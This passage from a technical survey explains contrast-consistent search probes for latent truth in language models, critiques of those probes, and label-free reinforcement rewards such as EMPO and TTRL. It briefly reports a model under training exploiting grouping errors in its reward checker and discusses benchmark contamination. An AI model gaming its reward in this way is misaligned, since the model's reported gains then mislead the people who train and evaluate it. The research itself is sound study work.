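Normalisation is necessary because the two texts in a pair differ in two ways. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. A probe that only detected the word "Yes" could give every pair scores of 1 and 0, which are perfectly consistent and confident but have nothing to do with truth. CCS therefore subtracts the average of each group:

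$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+)=\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-)=\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average activation of the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ that of the "No" texts. (In practice, Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations.) The two groups then have the same centre, so the last word should no longer be enough to separate them.

The probe computes a score $p(x)$ for each text from these normalised activations. Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

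$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\bigl[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\bigr]^2,\qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\bigl\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\bigr\}^2.$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores sum to one, so by itself it would let the probe give every text a score of 0.5. The confidence loss penalises this because it is zero only when one of the scores is 0. By itself, the confidence loss would let the probe score both texts 0.

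After training, both $p(x_i^+)$ and $1-p(x_i^-)$ are estimates that the answer is "yes", so the prediction is their average:

$$\tilde p(q_i)=\tfrac12\bigl[p(x_i^+)+(1-p(x_i^-))\bigr].$$

The table works through four pairs of scores.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | $\tilde p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
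| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.05, because both penalties treat the two texts alike. Training can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set, which requires gold labels and keeps the reported accuracy from falling below 50%. They also propose using conjunctions to avoid the need for labels. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so the group containing such conjunctions should be the false one.

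### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which included product reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about a passage. They gave every task two possible answers and used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with each answer correct equally often. They mainly compared CCS with zero-shot answering, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Models are often biased towards one answer whatever the question, so the researchers calibrated this baseline by moving the threshold until the two answers came up equally often. The table shows average percentage accuracy across the datasets.

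| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was four points more accurate than asking the model, but more than half of that advantage came from T5 alone. CCS was right only 62% of the time on GPT-J, the only "decoder-only" model in the table, meaning it has no separate part for reading the question. OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's LLaMA share this design. But CCS depended less on how the researchers worded the prompts. The standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated baseline.

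A probe trained on one task often worked on others. For example, probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. This is some evidence that the models represent something like correctness similarly across tasks, since a probe that had learned a quirk of the reviews shouldn't work on other tasks.

Burns and colleagues tested the original hope most directly with misleading prompts. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the model to continue the pattern even if it internally represented the right answer. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

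It isn't clear that the prompts worked by misleading the model. In a footnote, the researchers report that a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the original prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual. The result also depended on where they read the activations. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which produces the answer. When CCS used activations from the decoder, the prompts lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as they lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers. None of the tests involved a model that had learned to lie.

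The balanced answers in these datasets also helped CCS. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) showed that imbalance can prevent CCS from finding the truth direction. Normalisation is a likely reason. Suppose truth adds 1 to some quantity in the activations and falsehood subtracts 1. If "yes" is right for half the questions, the "Yes" texts average 0, and normalisation leaves them at 1 and −1. If "yes" is right for 90%, they average 0.8, so normalisation moves the true ones to 0.2 and the false ones to −1.8. Truth then barely separates the two texts in a pair for nine questions out of ten, and another feature can easily stand out more. Someone with no labels wouldn't know whether the answers were balanced.

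### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss has no special connection to truth. (Farquhar also led the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy.) Their first theorem is about any feature $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to every question, on whatever basis. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

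$$p(x_i^+)=h(q_i),\qquad p(x_i^-)=1-h(q_i).$$

The theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss, and that its prediction for every question is $h(q_i)$. The proof is to substitute the scores into the definitions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\bigl[h(q_i)-(1-(1-h(q_i)))\bigr]^2=0,$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{h(q_i),\,1-h(q_i)\}^2=0,$$

$$\tilde p(q_i)=\tfrac12\bigl[h(q_i)+(1-(1-h(q_i)))\bigr]=h(q_i).$$

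The confidence loss is zero because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two scores must be 0.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, and the second theorem covers them. Take any probe $p$, and any way $g$ of answering the questions. There is another probe $p'$ that has exactly the same loss as $p$ and gives the answers in $g$. To construct it, keep both scores wherever $p$ already gives the answer in $g$, and replace each score $s$ with $1-s$ wherever it doesn't. In symbols,

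$$p'(x_i^{\pm})=p(x_i^{\pm})\oplus\bigl[f_p(q_i)\oplus g(q_i)\bigr],\qquad a\oplus b=(1-a)b+(1-b)a,$$

where $f_p(q_i)$ is 1 if $\tilde p(q_i)$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The term in square brackets is 0 where the two answers match and 1 where they differ.

For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first pair sums to 1.1 and the second to 0.9, so both have a consistency loss of 0.01. The original confidence loss would change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues regard this as a flaw and use a symmetric version for the second theorem,

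$$\min\bigl\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-),\,1-p(x_i^+),\,1-p(x_i^-)\bigr\}^2,$$

which is 0.01 for both pairs.

The theorems show that probes for arbitrary features exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can detect a feature only if the model encodes it in a suitable form. Few models are likely to encode, for example, whether a question has an even number of letters. Burns and colleagues claimed that few features inside a model would be as consistent as truth. This is a claim about what models contain, so no theorem about the loss can refute it. But the theorems show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth. Whether it has depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, and finding that out takes experiments.

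### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran three experiments with prompts that contained another feature for the probe to find. They used the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, the 11-billion-parameter T5, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Because the result can depend on a probe's random starting weights, they trained 50 probes in each condition.

In one experiment, the model read a film review followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". For a random half of the reviews, the researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of both versions in the contrast pair, and for the rest they added "Shed". On Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell from a high level to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

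Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would score both halves of a "Banana" pair 1, for a consistency loss of 1. To get a low loss, the probe has to give high scores to "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed" and low scores to "positive. Shed" and "negative. Banana". A linear probe can do this if the model's activations have a separate direction for the combination of the two words. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues make this argument in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). Normalisation removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves the combination in place.

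Examples in real datasets are unlikely to end in "Banana" or "Shed", so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. On Chinchilla and T5, probes trained without labels mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The instruction-tuned T5 was more robust, so the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result. A probe trained on gold labels could still classify the reviews correctly, so the activations did contain the right answer.

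The third experiment used an implicit opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the prompt gave worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. The prompt said that she avoids saying "company" because she is against capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics.

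This experiment is the most realistic of the three but has the weakest evidence. Other label-free methods stayed accurate on Chinchilla, and the instruction-tuned T5 was accurate whether or not the prompt included Alice's politics. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three different models. They did reproduce the random-word effect, and found a weaker effect for Alice's explicit opinion.

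### Why a simpler method does nearly as well

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences $\tilde\phi(x_i^+)-\tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ and classified each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. This method has no consistency loss, yet its average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

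Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found that the two methods also tend to give the same answers, more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. They take this as support for the view that the consistency condition contributes little. A calculation by Laurito and colleagues suggests that PCA includes a similar condition of its own. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

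$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=E[X^2]+E[Y^2]-2E[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the halves are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA and CCS therefore favour much the same features, prominent ones with opposite values in the two halves. Truth is such a feature, and Alice's opinion and the random words also become such features once the model has combined them with the answer.

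In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) show that the confidence loss in CCS matters more than the consistency loss. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B with each loss removed in turn, using five datasets on which the full method works well. With only the consistency loss, average accuracy was between 60% and 70%. With only the confidence loss, it was between 81% and 100%, close to the full method's 87% to 100%.

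The confidence loss is meant to stop the probe from scoring everything 0.5, but preventing that in other ways didn't restore the accuracy. Schouten and Bloem found that the loss also pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Without the loss, the probe can settle on a direction in which they barely vary. Both halves then score close to 0.5 and sum to one, which makes them trivially consistent.

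CCS seems to succeed mainly because the two texts in each contrast pair are nearly identical apart from the answer. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) credits the pairs, not the particular loss, for the method's success. Probes with random weights and no training averaged 63.9% accuracy across five datasets, while CCS averaged 71.1% and supervised probes 86.7%. Training with the CCS loss therefore added only about seven points over random probes on these datasets. Random probes can beat 50% partly because the researchers choose the better of the two ways to assign "yes" and "no".

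### Why coherence can't single out truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, using contrast pairs made from plain statements about science and companies, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the reported runs, but were only 50% to 57% accurate.

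In two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. In one of these layers, the average score was 0.99 for statements without a negation and 0.01 for statements with one, although only about half of each kind were true. Normalisation should have prevented this but didn't. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better normalisation might fix the problem, but their main objection doesn't depend on it.

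Their objection is that many properties besides truth obey the same rule. If $x$ is a statement and $P(x)$ is any property of it, such as being commonly believed, then for any probability function

$$\Pr\bigl(x\wedge P(x)\bigr)+\Pr\bigl(\neg x\vee\neg P(x)\bigr)=1.$$

A statement is either both true and commonly believed, or it is false or not commonly believed, so the probabilities of these two cases always sum to one. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" could therefore be as consistent as one that tracked truth, and so could a probe that tracked "believed by most people". On the question of whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis, this last probe might score "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1, for a loss of only 0.01. Requiring the scores to obey all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it wouldn't come close to isolating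 truth. This is the alternative systems objection to coherentism, applied to a model's internal states.

Even a probe that found the right feature wouldn't show how sure the model is. Suppose a model considers a statement 60% likely. Scores of 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation would match that but have a loss of 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 would have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore favours extreme scores however uncertain the model is. Fry and colleagues tested probes in UnifiedQA on a set of yes/no questions. The probe on the encoder's activations gave more confident scores than the one on the decoder's, but it was right only 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe.

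Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that even an accurate probe's output would count as the model's belief. They compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what he believes. To count as a belief, the information also has to guide what the model does. An accurate probe would still be useful to someone who only wants the right answer, so this point matters more for detecting lies than for finding truth.

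### Repairs

Some of the failures have a partial fix. Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation, which works as follows:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair.
2. Group the pairs whose averages are similar.
3. Normalise the activations separately within each group, again treating the two kinds of answer separately.
4. Train CCS or run PCA on the result.

Anything the two halves of a pair share, such as "Banana" or Alice's stated opinion, stays in their average and determines the pair's group. Truth should largely cancel out of the average, because one half is true and the other false, so the grouping doesn't remove it. Within the "Banana" group, the combination of "Banana" with "positive" or "negative" is the same for every pair, so normalisation subtracts it.

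The table shows average accuracy at judging film reviews, using Mistral 7B.

| Distraction and method | Standard normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words, PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion, PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalisation recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases without training on labels. But it can't remove a distracting feature that has opposite values in the two halves, because that feature cancels out of the average just as truth does.

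Schouten and Bloem found a distraction of this kind in an unmodified dataset, COPA, which asks which of two options is the more likely cause or effect of an event. For example, the options for "The host served dinner to his guests" were that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The most prominent direction in Llama 2 separated unpleasant options from pleasant ones, and using it to choose answers gave only 53% accuracy.

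They found it by replacing the CCS loss with a problem that has an exact solution. They argue that a good direction is one in which the halves cancel out strongly relative to how much the activations vary. One version of this amounts to finding the unit vector $n$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(n^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^+)\bigr)\bigl(n^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^-)\bigr).$$

Each product is negative when the two halves lie on opposite sides of zero, and the sum is lowest when they lie far apart. The solution doesn't depend on random starting weights, which had caused the accuracy of CCS on COPA to range from 51% to 68%. The method also ranks all the other directions by how strongly they separate the pairs. On COPA, two directions stood out, and the second-ranked one was 70% accurate.

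A user can therefore use the ranking to detect that the pairs differ in more than one way, but not to tell which direction is truth. Schouten and Bloem identified the sentiment direction by reading the examples with the most extreme values, and they needed gold labels to learn that the other direction was more accurate. Where the pairs differed in only one obvious way, the new method was about as accurate as CCS.

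Fry and colleagues tried a different objective. It rewards directions in which the halves of a pair are far apart and penalises those in which their midpoint is far from zero:

$$L_{\text{MD}}=(\lambda-1)\,\sigma_d^2+\lambda\,\sigma_m^2.$$

Here $\sigma_d^2$ is the average squared distance between the two halves along the direction, $\sigma_m^2$ is the average squared sum of their positions, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. With the best $\lambda$, average accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for PCA. But the researchers used gold labels to choose that $\lambda$. When they set it to imitate CCS instead, accuracy was 71.8%, so most of the improvement over CCS came from using the labels.

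The need for contrast pairs also limits where any of these methods can be used. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, notes that CCS still requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases. Researchers continue to build on CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it as the basis for measuring how robust a model's latent knowledge is. However, no label-free method was reliable in the 2026 stress tests by Canavan and colleagues.

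### Knowledge or a character's opinion

Cluster normalisation removes distracting features, but it doesn't help to distinguish a model's knowledge from its representation of a character's beliefs. Language models can imitate many kinds of writer, and imitating someone well requires some representation of that person's beliefs. A person who thinks a statement is true usually thinks its negation is false, so a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts.

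The experiments with Alice look like examples of this, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for the version with explicit opinions. The probe may only detect whether the last word of the text matches the word Alice used, which doesn't require representing anyone's beliefs.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also tested whether an instruction changes what the probes find. They asked Chinchilla to judge answers to TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. In some prompts, they first told it to interpret each question literally and not to fall for common myths. In others, they said that a Professor Smith had been given the same instruction. Both versions made the label-free probes more accurate, especially PCA and another clustering method. They argue that the instruction shouldn't matter if the probes were reading a fixed store of knowledge.

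Laurito and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral 7B on a different set of true and false claims, many of them chosen to exploit misconceptions.

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instruction | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| PCA | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on gold labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

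They interpret the differences as a change in the quality of the knowledge that the model is simulating. The last row suggests a simpler explanation, at least for this model. A probe trained on gold labels was equally accurate with all three prompts, so the information about which claims were true was available each time. The instruction seems to have made that information more prominent, and the label-free methods depend on how prominent it is.

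One reply to the problem of simulated characters is that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, who attribute this reply to Burns, expect the list to be long, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

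Even if the list were short, someone would still have to choose from it. "True" and "believed by most people" give the same answer to most questions, so only questions that most people get wrong can tell them apart. Using those questions requires knowing the right answers, which consistency can't provide.

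## Agreement and confidence as training rewards

Voting, semantic entropy and CCS all leave the model unchanged. Researchers have also trained models by rewarding answers that match the model's other answers or that it gives with confidence. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, but it normally needs gold labels or a program that can check answers, whereas a reward computed from the model's own answers needs neither. Training this way could also save computation later, since a model that has learned to give its most common answer at the first attempt doesn't need 40 samples to find it.

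### When the score becomes the target

Using a score as a training reward changes the answer distribution that the score measures, whereas using it to detect errors leaves the distribution fixed. Take the model that named Canberra as Australia's capital six times in ten, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. A user can treat its semantic entropy of 0.90 as a warning that the answer may be arbitrary. Training that rewards low entropy could reduce it to 0 equally well by making the model always answer Canberra or always answer Sydney.

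An AUROC computed before training therefore measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones in the original model, not in a model that has learned to raise the score.

### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle many times:

1. Sample a group of responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to a question $x$.
2. Give each response a reward $r_i$.
3. Compare each reward with the group's average.
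4. Adjust the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes the comparison by computing an "advantage" for each response:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the source of the reward from the optimiser, which determines how far each update moves the model. Replacing gold labels with a label-free signal changes only the source. With either source, if five of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the five have an advantage of 0.77 and the three have an advantage of −1.29.

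Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $\pi$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$. The goal is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

The first term is the average reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's responses, which is zero if the two models are identical. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started. In practice the penalty is often weak. Shafayat and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, and some methods drop it.

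If all eight responses to a question give the same answer, they all receive the same reward for agreement. Because rewards are compared within the group, every advantage is then zero, and the question has no direct effect on the model. Self-consistent errors therefore go uncorrected. Rewards for agreement act only on questions where the model's answers vary, which is also where confabulations occur.

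### Four rewards

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts these rewards into two families. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) One compares several responses, and the other uses the model's token probabilities within a single response.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the simplest reward of the first kind. It pays 1 to each response whose final answer $a(y_i)$ matches the most frequent answer $\hat a$:

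$$r_{\text{vote}}(y_i)=\mathbb{1}\bigl[a(y_i)=\hat a\bigr].$$

Shafayat and colleagues use the same reward. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, introduce entropy-minimised policy optimisation (EMPO), which pays each response the share of the group that has the same meaning:

$$r_{\text{EMPO}}(y_i)=\frac{|C(y_i)|}{G},$$

where $C(y_i)$ is the cluster of responses with the same meaning as $y_i$. In the Australian example, the majority-vote reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the other two cities. EMPO's rewards are 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne.

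The second family doesn't need to compare answers. Let a response have $T$ tokens, and let $\pi_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at step $t$. Self-certainty, the reward in a method called Intuitor, is the average distance of these distributions from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

$$r_{\text{SC}}(y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(U\,\|\,\pi_t\bigr).$$

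The token-entropy reward is the average entropy of the same distributions with the sign reversed:

$$r_{\text{ent}}(y)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(\pi_t).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, self-certainty is 0 and the entropy reward is −0.69. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.51 and the entropy reward is −0.33. At 0.99 and 0.01, they are 1.61 and −0.06. Both rewards rise as the model becomes more confident, but the entropy reward can't go above 0, while self-certainty keeps growing as the unlikely token's probability approaches zero.

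Rewards of this second kind can be computed for any text, including text with no short final answer to compare. They can also differ between responses that reach the same answer, so they can still provide a training signal when all the responses agree. However, they mix confidence about the answer with confidence about its wording, a problem that semantic entropy was designed to solve.

One of many proposed variants, from *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), uses the intermediate steps of a response. It measures how often the model, when stopped partway through its reasoning, already finds the response's final answer more likely than the answers other responses reached. The reward is higher if this happens at most steps and if the model stops favouring other answers early in its reasoning. On a set of competition maths problems, a small Llama model trained this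 way reached 51.2% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with gold labels.

### What EMPO minimises

Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe EMPO as minimising semantic entropy, which is approximately right. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses in cluster $c$. Semantic entropy and EMPO's average reward are

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,\qquad \bar r=\sum_c p_c\cdot p_c=\sum_c p_c^2.$$

The average reward is the probability that two responses drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have the same meaning. A reward of $\ln p_c$ would make the average exactly $-H$. EMPO uses $p_c$ as the reward instead. This ranks the clusters in the same order, and the average is still highest when every response has the same meaning. In the Australian example, the entropy is 0.90 and the average reward is 0.46. If the shares move from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.61 and the average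 reward rises to 0.67.

EMPO discourages runner-up answers less than a majority-vote reward does. If three clusters contain 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of the responses, the average reward is 0.345. Responses in the second cluster earn 0.35, so training slightly encourages them. A majority-vote reward would discourage them as much as those in the third.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues recognise that a model could get this reward by becoming confident in wrong answers. They therefore skip questions with very high semantic entropy, because the largest cluster is unreliable, and questions with very low semantic entropy, because more training might only add overconfidence. Following earlier work, they also remove the KL penalty to improve performance.

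Grouping errors also matter more in training than in detection. When the researchers grouped answers with DeBERTa, the small entailment model that Farquhar and colleagues had also tried, the model being trained often learned to exploit the grouping mistakes. Training on general questions worked only after they switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter model built to check whether two answers are equivalent. That checker was itself trained on supervised data, although it was not given the gold labels for the training questions.

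### EMPO's results

EMPO did as well on mathematics as training with gold labels. Training on 20,000 unlabelled problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy across five maths benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with gold labels. The 1.5-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 28.1% to 42.1%, compared with 42.0% with gold labels.

The researchers also trained general Qwen2.5 models on 18,000 questions from physics, economics, social science and other fields. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which is a broad multiple-choice test.

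| Model size | Untrained | Untrained, five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | GRPO with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| 7 billion | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| 14 billion | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

EMPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 18 points, but five worked examples in the prompt (second column) raised it by 15 without any training. For the smallest model, the examples helped slightly more than EMPO. On GPQA, where random guessing scores 25%, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored only 15.9%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Much of EMPO's gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the requested form. The best evidence for a further benefit comes from the 14-billion-parameter model, where EMPO beat the worked examples by seven points.

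Zhang, Wu and colleagues also gave the maths models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but with many attempts the untrained model caught up and sometimes overtook them. The researchers conclude that EMPO mainly makes a model more likely to choose reasoning it could already produce. GRPO with gold labels showed the same pattern, so this limit isn't specific to label-free rewards.

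EMPO only works if the starting model is fairly consistent. Llama 3 base models gave such inconsistent answers that training didn't converge, so the researchers used instruction-tuned versions instead. EMPO then raised the average maths accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 20.8% to 26.3%, while training with gold labels raised it to 27.0%.

### Training on the test questions

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), Zuo and colleagues train a model on a test's questions without their answers, then measure its accuracy on the same questions. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common answer becomes the target. 32 of the responses are used in the GRPO update. The target is recalculated as the model changes, so it can change during training. Small and difficult tests need more repetition. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024, a maths exam with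 30 problems, and ten through the 500 competition problems of MATH-500.

The table shows percentage accuracy for single responses before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC (maths competition) | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
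| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large in mathematics but small on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, where wrong answers can spread over only a few options. The method also did little for some weaker models. Mistral Nemo, for example, fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME.

Training on the test questions makes the results a poor guide to performance on new questions, even though it doesn't leak the answers. Zuo and colleagues therefore also tested each trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B model on the benchmarks it hadn't trained on, where it also improved. Shafayat and colleagues kept training and test questions separate in their main experiments. On two of their three training sets, the majority-vote reward matched the best accuracy reached by training with gold labels. On the third, it reached about 75% of the gold-label result before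 accuracy fell.

One result from TTRL is hard to explain if training only teaches the model to give the vote's answer in a single response. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample vote on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2% with training. The most common answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on many problems. Single responses after training were also right more often than the original model's 64-sample vote.

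Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success of training on wrong votes to what they call a "lucky hit". When the vote is wrong, responses with a different wrong answer still correctly get a reward of 0. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those that gold labels would have given. That 92% is weak evidence that the rewards are useful, because when about 13% of responses are right, giving every response a 0 would match the gold labels 87% of the time and teach the model nothing. The update from a group of responses depends on which ones get a 1, and when the vote is wrong, those are all wrong and any right ones get 0.

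Results by difficulty suggest that some of the improvement came from finishing answers within the token limit rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math was right on 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest. A model limited by its mathematical ability should do much better on easy problems. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, so many probably ran out of space before reaching an answer. Training cut the average length to 624 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.2% on the easiest problems and 39.2% on the hardest.

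### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for gold labels. The effect of random rewards largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 exam, and models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families improved little or got worse.

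The review lists three competing explanations for the gains. The first is that a standard safeguard called clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, happens to reinforce the model's existing habits, including a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The third is that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and that the gains depend on the strength of the starting model and also occur outside the Qwen family. The review leaves the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, settings and models.

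*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. It also notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

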